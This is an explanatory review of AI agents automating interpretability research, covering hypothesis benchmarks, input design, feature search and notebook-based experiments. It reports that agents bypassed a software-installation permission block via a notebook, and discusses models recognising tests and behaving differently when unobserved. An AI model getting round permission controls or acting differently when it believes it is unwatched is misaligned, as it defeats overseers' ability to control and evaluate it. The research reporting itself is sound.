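If the result refutes the hypothesis, HYVE proposes another, taking the rejected one into account. It can try up to three hypotheses per component and receives the five labels only at the end.

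In the model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, HYVE (running on Claude Sonnet 4.6) began by comparing the first MLP layer's outputs for different tokens. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, which were within 0.07 of each other. HYVE proposed that the layer detects "x". It then swapped the layer's outputs between "x" and another token, and the model's answers changed almost completely to match the swap (normalised effects of 0.97 and 0.99). HYVE correctly labelled the layer an indicator.

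Khan and colleagues tested HYVE with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component labels correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Marks for component descriptions | 46% | 58% | 59% | 25% |
| Task descriptions correct | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because a simple rule that ignores activations would get 104 of the 163 labels right, or 64%. Every attention head in the benchmark is an aggregator or a router, and every MLP is a mapper, a combiner or an indicator. The rule labels every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper. Qwen3-Coder barely beats this rule, though Claude beats it by 15 points.

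An agent can also work out a model's task without understanding its components, because it sees examples of inputs and outputs. On 31 of the models, Khan and colleagues compared HYVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, using the same Claude model for both. Each described 77% of the tasks correctly. But Claude Code intervened on the internals of the model it was studying in only 15 cases. In another 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining 4 it never loaded the model.

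The marks for component descriptions are therefore the best measure of how good the guesses were. Two language models gave each description zero, half or full marks, and the lower mark counted. On a sample, their marks agreed well with human raters' marks. In one description that earned half marks, HYVE correctly said that a head averages over earlier positions to compute the fraction of "x" tokens. But it wrongly added that the head attends mostly to the "x" tokens, when it attends to all earlier tokens equally.

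### Why plausible guesses still go wrong

The stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. One of the researchers rated the fit from 0 to 2 for 17 components. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini each averaged 1.94, and only one hypothesis from each went beyond the evidence. Qwen3-Coder averaged 1.41 and often lost points for adding details that its observations did not support.

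More of the failures came during validation. Human raters gave GPT-5.4's test plans the highest average score, 1.71 out of 2, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans averaged only 1.24 because many tested just part of the hypothesis. For example, switching off a head can show that the model depends on it, but not whether the head attends to all earlier tokens or only to some. Khan and colleagues conclude that hypothesis generation may not be the main bottleneck by itself.

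That conclusion needs care, because a hypothesis can fit the observations and still be wrong. Khan and colleagues also ran HYVE without validation, writing the final description directly from the first hypothesis. Gemini's score fell from 59% to 53%, Claude's from 58% to 51%, and GPT-5.4's from 46% to 45%. The first hypotheses therefore accounted for most of the scores. Most of the errors in the final descriptions were probably already in the first hypotheses, and the tests failed to catch them.

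Even so, running the full loop with the three commercial language models cost only $0.40 to $1.76 per model in fees. At that price, a researcher could collect several competing explanations of a component and spend their own time telling them apart.

### How well do small circuits represent real models?

The benchmark circuits are much simpler than those in ordinary language models. They have about two components on average, compared with 26 heads in the GPT-2 circuit. Each component carries out a known step of a program, and the training method penalised contributions from outside the circuit, which makes backup components like those in GPT-2 less likely. HYVE also starts with the circuit already identified, although finding it is a large part of the work in a real study.

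Khan and colleagues therefore tried HYVE on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model from Meta, using a circuit that other researchers had found for sums of the form A + B + C. Of the ten components they selected, five were attention heads that carry the three numbers to the final token, and one was an MLP that the model needs for the task. The other four seemed to contain the answer when read with the logit lens or a similar method, but switching them off hardly affected the model's accuracy. The team included these four to see whether an agent would mistake a correlation for a cause.

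| Model running HYVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini's descriptions were the best on the synthetic circuits but by far the worst here, often because it treated logit-lens signals as causal. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that benchmark scores don't reliably predict how an agent will do on a real model.

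Claude's best result concerned a head that attends mostly to the third number, C. Claude first proposed that this head is the main carrier of C, but switching it off did not reduce the model's accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head is a backup for two stronger heads, and a further test supported this. The researchers' own measurements also support it. With the two stronger heads off, the model still got 41% of sums right, and switching off the backup as well reduced this to 12%.

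Researchers had to make a similar inference in 2022, when they switched off GPT-2's Name Mover heads and performance barely fell. Claude's task was easier because backup heads were well known by then and HYVE's prompt listed the other components. Claude still did more than fill in a template, because it responded to a surprising result with a better hypothesis.

### Drawing hypotheses from the literature

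HYVE's users decide which circuit to explain. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) starts from a much broader goal, such as using interpretability to make language models safer. Its four agents propose hypotheses, run experiments, check the results and decide what to revise. People set the goal and the criteria for success.

The hypothesis agent searches two knowledge graphs, which are databases that store papers together with the links between them. One covers about 13,000 interpretability studies, sorted by what they examined, in what setting and with which methods. The other covers 43 million papers in 26 fields. Given a question, Mechanist takes these steps:

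1. It rewrites the question in the terms of each relevant field. For the question of whether language and reasoning are separable in a language model, it looks for work on reasoning circuits in models and on separate brain networks for language and general problem-solving.
2. It writes the abstract of an imaginary paper that would answer the question, and looks for real papers that resemble it.
3. It follows citations and shared methods or topics from those papers to others that the search missed.
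4. It ranks the results and uses them to form hypotheses. Combinations of methods and topics that few researchers have tried are possible new directions.

This method led to Mechanist's study of belief. Psychologists test whether children understand that someone else can hold a false belief. Mechanist adapted this test by telling a model that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and asking either where the final really is or where James thinks it is. It then looked for the attention heads that each answer depends on.

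Wang, Fang and colleagues present four case studies:

| Topic | Finding | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory safety | A model became less safe after training on safe-looking advice written by an unsafe model | 48.6% unsafe answers, against 18.3% when a normal model wrote the advice |
| Belief | Pythia-1B, a small open model, uses different heads for facts and for other people's beliefs | Switching off one head cut accuracy on other people's beliefs from 86% to 34% |
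| Correcting belief errors | Strengthening the relevant heads improved Pythia-1B's answers | A net gain of 8.8 points, against 3.1 from a hint in the prompt |
| DNA design | Steering one feature in Evo 2, a model of DNA, produced more sequences for spiral-shaped protein regions | 56.6% predicted spiral content, against 43.8% without steering |

These experiments had sensible controls. In the DNA study, for instance, steering a random feature had no effect. Mechanist also repeated the laboratory-safety experiment with pictures of fruit. A model that preferred bananas drew other fruit, and a second model trained on those pictures drew bananas 25.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% for a control.

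### Who judged the novelty?

Mechanist, Claude Code and an earlier research system called AI Scientist each used Claude Opus 4.8 to generate ten hypotheses in each of four areas. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the hypotheses for novelty, impact and testability, and gave Mechanist the highest scores. The three human experts in the evaluation judged how well each system could test claims from 16 existing papers, not the new hypotheses.

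The team also asked each system for 140 hypotheses per area and measured how much the hypotheses differed in meaning. Without the knowledge graph, Mechanist's hypotheses were more alike. Variety helps avoid repetition, but varied hypotheses can still be bad.

The claims that the four case studies are novel come from Wang, Fang and colleagues themselves, and at least two of the studies are close to earlier work. The laboratory-safety study builds on subliminal learning, in which one model passes on a trait to another through training data that seems unrelated to it. Five months earlier, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had shown in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that text can pass on a trait even when it contradicts that trait. They told a model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase insults about dolphins. A second model trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins as its favourite animal 18.1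 points more often than a control. Wang, Fang and colleagues cite that paper but present the use of contradictory data as an advance. Their own contribution is extending the effect to images and to a safety risk.

The belief study also has a precedent. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each parameter, to look for the parameters that language models need for questions about false beliefs. Altering as few as 0.001% of the parameters significantly reduced performance. Mechanist used the same measure to find its belief heads, but the paper does not cite this work. The belief study does go further by separating two kinds of belief question and following the heads through training.

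Human researchers also build on earlier work, and both extensions are reasonable studies. They show that agents can find and fill gaps near known results, but they are weaker evidence that agents can find questions that change what other researchers do. The four successes were chosen, so they cannot show how often Mechanist's ideas produce nothing useful.

### When experts judge the result

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used much stricter judges. They obtained the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model usage and additional credit for GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a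 conference submission.

One question, which was close to interpretability, was whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits and control it by changing the weights. The other was how to build an alarm that uses the internals of a model for tabular data (such as spreadsheets) to detect when the model's accuracy has dropped on new data.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented GPUs and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were also good, and both reviewers said the ideas resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1.

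David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected to most of the choices behind it:

- **Traits:** the agent picked five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", without a principled reason, and the results did not hold up when it expanded the set to ten.
- **Measurement:** it trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. This could make its control over the trait look stronger than it was.
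- **Data:** the training sets were small, and the agent gave little reason for their size or content.
- **Purpose:** the main result conceded that changing weights worked no better than steering activations in a fair comparison, and the paper did not show what else the method could be used for.

Africa added that the agent had missed the point of the original study, which was partly to create a space that researchers could search when training future personas. He did find one result interesting. Training a model on narrow harmful examples can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that copying only the style of such examples did not have this effect.

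In the alarm paper, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no internal signal could work well. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The paper then recommended an alarm that didn't use the model's internals and closely resembled published methods. The alarm's score for telling harmful changes from harmless ones fell from 0.76 on synthetic data to 0.60 on real data (0.5 is no better than chance).

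### Good first ideas, poor later ones

Each agent started with its most ambitious idea and abandoned it after a quick test. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The alarm agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never changed direction over the remaining 100-plus hours. As Africa put it, the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

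The two agents seem to have gone wrong in different ways. Nguyen confirmed from experience that the alarm agent's signals do not work, so the agent was right to drop them, but it did not find a new idea to replace them. The personality agent dropped its main claim, that traits would carry over to behaviours it had not trained, after one early test found no effect. Africa suspected that failures of this kind were largely due to the small training sets. If so, the agent may have dropped a good hypothesis because it used too little data.

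The study is limited to two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors had taken months. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

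More time would probably not have helped much. Both agents used less than half of their model-usage budget, and the reviewers complained mainly about which experiments the agents chose, not how many they ran. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, although that agent did find suitable real-world data. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.

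### Which part is still scarce?

Plausible first hypotheses are now easy to get. An agent can suggest roles for the components of a small circuit for a dollar or two, and can list approaches to a research question that experts recognise as similar to their own. A wrong guess about a component also wastes little time. If an agent suggests that a head carries the number C, researchers can switch the head off and get some evidence within minutes.

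Good judgment about which hypotheses deserve serious work is still scarce. If a team needs a week to test each idea properly, it can test about 50 a year. Mechanist's 140 hypotheses in one area would keep that team busy for almost three years, so it would benefit more from a better way to pick the best ten than from another 140. Mistakes in choosing hypotheses also waste more time, because researchers may not learn for months whether a question was worth asking.

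Agents do better when the task has a clear measure of progress. *TasteVal*, an October 2026 benchmark, found that a newer Claude model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on set tasks. In an earlier Anthropic project, ideas from people did not help automated researchers. Interpretability questions rarely have such a measure. In both of Kirgis and colleagues' cases, people had already chosen the question, so even that study did not test whether an agent could find an important one by itself.

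## Can agents design the inputs that test a hypothesis?

Agents can usually write texts that test a feature well once someone tells them which concept to look for, but they are less reliable at acting on the results. The main benchmark for writing test inputs leaves out the hardest ones to write, which are scenarios that a capable model treats as real.

### Why the inputs decide what an experiment can show

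Suppose a feature fires (has a high activation) on news reports from Lisbon. It may track the Portuguese language, the topic of Portugal or the format of a news report. Adding more reports from Lisbon cannot settle the matter, because all three explanations predict the same result. A few other texts can:

| Test text | Fires if it tracks the language | Fires if it tracks the topic | Fires if it tracks the format |
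|---|---|---|---|
| English news report about Portugal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Portuguese instructions for a washing machine | Yes | No | No |
| English news report about Norway | No | No | Yes |

A contrast set is a group of inputs that differ in only a few chosen respects. Gardner and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 for test sets made by slightly editing existing examples, usually so that the right answer changes.

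A poorly chosen contrast between inputs can mislead many studies at once. Several groups had looked for "reasoning" features by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and keeping the features that differed most. But the solutions also use words such as "wait" and "therefore" more often. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset by inserting a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features responded to the words alone, though some only weakly.

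A language model (Gemini 3 Pro) then guessed what each feature that passed this test detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. The model had up to ten rounds per feature, and none of the 248 features it examined survived. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down". The standard is strict, since a model with ten attempts might find counterexamples for almost any feature, and Ma and colleagues allow that reasoning may be spread over many features. Still, the whole procedure found problems that the original contrasts had missed, and it took about three hours per combination on one A100.

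### The first agents that chose their own inputs

Early automated systems described a component from a fixed set of examples. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) instead let a language model choose the inputs to more than 2,000 small functions whose rules the researchers knew. One function scored words by their connection to road transport. GPT-4 tried six unrelated words, and only "car" scored high. It then tried bicycles, aeroplanes, buses and boats, and narrowed the concept to ground vehicles.

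GPT-4 was the best agent in the study, but failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It tended to start with everyday words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders. When the researchers gave it ten starting words, two of them relevant, its score on concept functions rose from 56% to 89%. Part of that gain came from the hint in the two relevant words. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* reports that Rott Shaham also blamed the failures on too little sampling where a function behaves irregularly.

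The same group then built MAIA, an agent that tests vision models by generating and editing pictures. It might show a bow tie on a pet and then on a child to see which part of the picture a neuron responds to. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) compared MAIA's descriptions of artificial neurons with human experts' descriptions, and judges preferred MAIA's 53% of the time. People still had to watch for confirmation bias and for conclusions drawn from too few images. Later agents, such as the one in *SAGE* (2025), write texts to test several competing explanations of an SAE feature.

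### How SAEScientist-Bench works

Khan and colleagues found that HYVE's test plans often covered only part of a hypothesis, but their benchmark scored the resulting explanations, not the inputs. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) studied agents whose main job was to write inputs. Each agent had to find the feature that best represents a given concept in Gemma-2-9B-IT, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The agent searched one of two Gemma Scope dictionaries, for layer 9 or layer 20, each with 131,072 features.

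The benchmark's 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, three of which appear at both layers. The concepts include six languages, cats, tax filing, job postings and clinical symptoms. An agent could send up to 64 texts at a time to a tool, which returned either the most active features or the activations of features it named. The agent could revise its texts as often as it liked within an hour, and then submitted one feature. Ten agents each attempted every task three times, writing about 49,000 texts in 600 runs.

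Tan and colleagues compared each submission with a reference feature from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. They used 20 texts per task that the agents never saw: eight that express the concept, eight that only seem to express it (such as English sentences about Portuguese) and four unrelated ones. A feature's activation on a text is the average of its three highest token activations. They gave each submission three scores.

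**Rank** measures how prominent the feature is among all the features in the dictionary:

Rank = 100 × 2r_ref / (r_f + r_ref).

Here r_f is the submitted feature's average rank when all features are sorted by activation on the eight concept texts, and r_ref is the same average for the reference. The reference scores 100 by definition, and a more prominent feature can score up to 200.

**Selectivity** measures how well the feature separates concept texts from the other twelve:

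Selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1).

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen concept text activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen control. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, which corresponds to a score of zero.

**Steering** measures whether adding the feature's direction makes Gemma express the concept:

Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4).

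GPT-4o rated, from 0 to 4, how relevant Gemma's answers to 20 unrelated instructions were to the concept. T_f is the average rating with steering, T_base is the average without steering, and T_random is the average when Gemma is steered in a random direction of equal length. The overall score is the average of the three.

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference features | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
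| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
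| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The top three overall scores are too close to rank, given how much they varied between runs. In selectivity, the best agent scored six points below the reference. Each task has 96 pairs of a concept text and a control, so this difference amounts to about three more pairs in the wrong order. But in steering, the best agent scored little more than half as much as the reference.

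Writing more texts did not guarantee a better result. Kimi K3 wrote 39 different texts per task on average and came first, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 and came seventh.

### The Portuguese task

Sol's search for a Portuguese feature shows how much the choice of texts matters. In its ninth request, Sol measured three features on six texts. One of the features was the reference, though Sol did not know that, and another was the one that Luna, Sonnet 5 and Grok each submitted in the same round of runs.

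| Sol's test text | Reference | Luna's choice | Sol's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings | 20.96 | 33.83 | 7.04 |
| Portuguese request for a restaurant table | 26.81 | 0.00 | 6.62 |
| English passage about the Portuguese language | 33.67 | 3.38 | 0.00 |
| Spanish translation of the Sunday passage | 0.00 | 7.02 | 0.00 |
| Galician translation of the Sunday passage | 8.62 | 28.92 | 4.19 |
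| List of Portuguese words | 23.08 | 0.00 | 5.04 |

Luna's choice looks best on the first text alone, but it can be ruled out because it does not fire on the restaurant request. A feature for Portuguese should fire regardless of topic. The English passage is evidence against the reference, which fired more strongly on it than on either Portuguese text. Sol chose the third feature, which responds weakly to both Portuguese texts and does not respond to the English and Spanish ones.

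Sol's feature then scored 100 for selectivity and 88.75 for steering, slightly above the reference's steering score of 85. But its average position in the dictionary was about 643, compared with 13 for the reference, so its Rank score was 100 × 26 / 655.6, or 3.97. That reduced its overall score to 64.24. Kimi K3 submitted the reference itself and scored 95 overall.

Kimi had also written sensible controls, including an English passage about tourism in Portugal. The reference stayed at zero on that passage, but Opus 4.8 measured it at 45.58 on a French passage about Brazil. Sol's English passage also mentions Brazil, while Kimi's tourism passage and the benchmark's controls do not. The reference may respond to Brazil as well as to Portuguese. Two texts are too few to establish this, but an English sentence about Brazilian football would be a quick test.

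The agents' texts were sometimes a harder test than the benchmark's, and Sol lost points for choosing a feature that passed the harder test. The reference feature for Portuguese has a perfect selectivity score, but adding Sol's English passage to the twelve controls would lower that score to about 85. Tan and colleagues had also checked most of the reference features on the same texts they later used for scoring, which favours the references.

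### How agents misread their measurements

Some agents wrote inputs with the right contrasts and then ignored the results. Opus 5 wrote a passage about a trip to a bakery in Portuguese, Spanish and English, which is an almost ideal way to test whether a feature responds to language or topic. The feature it submitted activated more strongly on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). The feature scored 41.7 for selectivity and zero for steering.

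GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with clinical symptoms. It ruled out features that respond to hospital administration or to any kind of complaint. It then tested its preferred candidate on the history of a patient with no symptoms. The activation was 70.25, which GLM dismissed as negligible in its report. The feature probably tracks the format of medical notes. When Tan and colleagues steered Gemma with it and asked for a two-sentence introduction, Gemma began "I am a 32-year-old male presenting with a history of hypertension".

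Opus 5 did much better on the cat task. Its first candidate reached 32.92 on a sentence about a sleeping cat, so it then tested words that only contain the letters "cat". The candidate reached 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", and Opus 5 rejected it in favor of the reference feature, which barely responded to either. Opus 5 therefore read one set of contrasts correctly and another wrongly, so a researcher cannot assume that an agent's conclusion follows from its data just because the experiment was well designed. A person can check the conclusion against the numbers in a few minutes if the agent keeps a full record.

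### What the steering gap shows

Tan and colleagues' agents could measure activations during their search but could not steer the model. A feature that detects a concept well does not necessarily make the model express it, so an agent could not have found out which of two equally selective features steers better. This limit could help explain the low steering scores, which Tan and colleagues treat as a sign that agents lag in causal validation.

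The scores suggest that such a test would have helped. Grok's average steering score was 31.47, but taking the best of its three submissions for each task gives 46.00, which closes more than half of the gap to the reference. This somewhat overstates the possible gain because it uses the final scores to choose the best submission. For Kimi, the same calculation closes only 28% of the gap. Still, agents often found a feature that steers well in one run and submitted a worse one in another.

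The source of the references could also matter. Tan and colleagues took some from public steering presets, which people had already chosen for their effect on the model. The only preset they name is for cats, and every agent got the same steering score on that task, probably because they all found the reference, so that preset explains none of the gap. For the tasks without presets, the paper describes choosing references by their activations, much as the agents did. The curators' choices still steered better, so if that was the whole procedure, part of the gap reflects worse choices by the agents.

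Steering strength was also fixed for each reference but not for the agents' features. For an agent's feature, Tan and colleagues tried several strengths on five prompts and rejected any that produced broken text. From the rest, they chose the strength that produced the most words related to the concept, or the weaker one in a tie. The references did not have to pass this filter, which may have given them an advantage. On the Portuguese task, Luna's feature received half the reference's strength and scored zero. More strength would probably not have helped, because Gemma's English was already breaking down and no Portuguese had appeared.

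The handicap did not always determine the result. For real-estate listings, the reference scored only 39 for steering, while the two features that agents mostly chose scored 90 and 94. However, the score does not measure text quality, and the higher-scoring feature produced broken output 52.5% of the time. Five prompts were evidently too few to find a steering strength that would not break the text.

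Better contrasts would have been enough on the Portuguese task. Three of the six features that agents submitted in that round steered well, and all three scored above 90 for selectivity. The other three scored zero for steering and only about 40 to 46 for selectivity. But across all tasks, agents averaged 83 to 93 for selectivity, and their features still steered poorly. So the gap is good evidence that activations are a weak guide to steering, and some evidence that agents choose worse features than expert curators. It provides little evidence of how well agents would test causes if they could. Rerunning the benchmark with a steering tool would answer that question.

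### Inputs that a model takes for real

In research on deception or sabotage, it matters a great deal whether a model can tell that an input is a test, because the model may behave differently when it believes that nobody is testing it. It hardly matters when the input is a sentence about cats.

There is growing evidence that models can often tell when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised alignment tests and often understood their exact purpose. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recounts that Anthropic at first found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had realised it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six models, and in each of them a probe on the residual stream could separate test prompts from ordinary ones,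 with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises research showing that the ability to recognise tests grows with model size. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. The same paper cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. But a researcher who sees good behaviour cannot assume that recognising the test made no difference.

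Removing the obvious signs of a test may not help much with larger models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes three clues: a test-like format such as multiple choice, a question the model remembers from a known benchmark, and a context that suggests someone is checking a particular ability. As the title indicates, larger models rely more on context. An agent can easily rewrite a multiple-choice question as a chat message or invent a new question, but removing the contextual clue requires a believable situation, including why the user is asking and why there is an opportunity to misbehave.

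Unrealistic inputs can also produce false findings about a model's internals. Suppose an agent looks for a deception feature by comparing 50 ordinary chats with 50 invented scenarios that tempt a model to lie. If the scenarios look staged, the feature that differs most may track whether the input looks like a test, not whether the model is lying. The contrast set needs staged and realistic versions of both the tempting and the harmless situations. The realistic temptations are the hardest to write, and SAEScientist-Bench has no task like this.

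Research on whether models recognise tests faces the same difficulty. One comparison in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* is between school maths problems and real chatbot conversations. These differ in subject as well as purpose, so a model or probe could separate them just by detecting the maths.

Researchers can sometimes alter the model instead of improving the inputs, as Anthropic did when it suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Nanda explains that Anthropic subtracted the difference in activations between a prompt like "you're in a test" and one like "you are talking to a real user". Two such prompts may differ in ways other than whether the model expects a test.

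To check that the method works, researchers have to know how the model behaves with real users. Hua and colleagues (2025) knew this because they had trained their model to act differently in tests, and adjusting its activations restored its normal behaviour. For most models nobody knows this, so researchers need situations taken from real use, or a person who knows the setting well enough to judge whether an agent's invented scenario is believable.

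## How much do agents speed up running experiments?

Agents can now write and run most of the code for an interpretability experiment. On tasks with a clear score, they can run hundreds of experiments in a few days with little supervision. Interpretability teams have published few time or cost figures, so the best measurements come from related safety research. Once agents speed up the coding, the time and hardware each run needs start to determine how quickly experiments get done.

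### Finding circuits before agents

Some of this work was automated before agents could do it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) divides the search for a circuit into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, with prompts and a metric to measure it. They then decide how finely to divide the model, for example into attention heads and MLPs. Finally, they patch the model repeatedly to remove every connection the behaviour does not need.

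Their algorithm, ACDC, automates only the patching. It treats the model as a graph in which an edge is a connection from one component to a later one. It starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Pick a component and one of the edges leading into it.
2. Replace what that edge carries with its value from a corrupted prompt, on which the behaviour does not occur.
3. Measure how much further this moves the model's predictions from those of the intact model.
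4. Remove the edge permanently if the change is below a threshold τ, and restore it otherwise.
5. Repeat for the remaining edges, then move on to earlier components.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. But the results depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers built from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced the values on edges with values from corrupted prompts, but found the exact circuit when it replaced them with zeros.

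ACDC has to test each edge separately. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects of all the edges together. Let e_clean and e_corr be what an edge carries on the ordinary and the corrupted prompt, and let L be the metric, such as the logit difference. Patching the edge changes L by approximately

ΔL ≈ (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂e_clean.

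The model runs once on each prompt, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every edge. The researcher averages each edge's scores over many pairs of prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages.

Attribution patching saves a great deal of compute on larger models. With 200 pairs of 20-token prompts, testing every edge of GPT-2 small takes about a minute of arithmetic on an H100. Gemma 2 9B has roughly 720,000 edges if counted the same way, and testing them all would take about 29 hours, while attribution patching would take less than a second.

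The estimates are rough. Syed and colleagues found that they correlated only weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) on a task about completing Python documentation. Their method still matched the circuits that people had found better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. They recommend using it first to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later version that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts (integrated gradients) to make the circuits more faithful to the model.

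These algorithms made one part of the experiment fast. People still had to write the surrounding code and fix its errors.

### Giving an agent a live notebook

Agents can take over much of that coding. Goodfire's 2025 post *You and Your Research Agent* describes the company's experience with an agent called Scribe. The main lesson was to let the agent work in a live Jupyter notebook, which runs code in small pieces and keeps the results in memory.

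Working in a notebook saves agents time because loading a large model can take minutes. An agent that runs a complete script has to reload the model after every trivial error, but in a notebook it can fix and rerun only the code that failed. If loading takes five minutes and the code has ten small bugs, the notebook saves 50 minutes. A notebook also keeps an experiment's code, figures and notes in one file, while agents that work with scripts tend to leave behind many near-identical versions. However, agents can use a notebook to bypass security settings. Goodfire saw agents try to install software, hit a permissions block, and then install it through the notebook.

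In an early test, Goodfire gave Scribe example code for the DNA model Evo 2, an existing SAE for that model and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find "interesting SAE features" related to known biology. Scribe found several, including feature 2812, which fires on DNA that codes for ribosomal RNA, a part of the cell's protein-making machinery. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported this feature in their paper on Evo 2. The result shows that Scribe could search an SAE's features and recognise one that experts also thought worth reporting.

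Scribe also ran other kinds of experiments. It steered an image generator using the difference between the generator's activations on smiling and frowning faces. It looked for the neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi, and it found a direction in a vision model's weights that researchers could remove to reduce unwanted memorisation.

Goodfire also found it useful to give several agents the same question. Agents doing research tend to try different approaches, and one success can be enough, whereas five agents writing the same software feature mostly waste effort. If each agent had an independent 20% chance of finding something useful, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is 67%. The gain is smaller when agents share habits and try similar things. Agreement between them is also weaker evidence than agreement between separate research groups, because copies of one model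 can make the same mistake.

Goodfire does not report how many hours Scribe saved. It warns that agents interpret their results too optimistically and that checking their work takes up researchers' time.

### Interpretability tools with a score

In the March 2026 post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a researcher describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 to design a better SAE. The test data were artificial activations built from about 16,000 known features, so a program could check whether the SAE had found them. The main score, F1, has a maximum of 1 and drops if a feature fires when it shouldn't or fails to fire when it should.

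Claude repeatedly chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes on one GPU and wrote a report. The SAEs' F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97 within another day, matching probes trained directly on the correct answers. The researcher had not thought an SAE could do that. For one of the improvements, Claude went online and found a 2010 paper that the researcher had never heard of, then adapted its older method for finding sparse features.

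The researcher had supplied some of the other ideas. Claude tended to keep building on whatever worked first, and in one round it concluded that an idea had failed when a bug had kept the code from testing it. The researcher has not been able to show that the new design works better on real language models.

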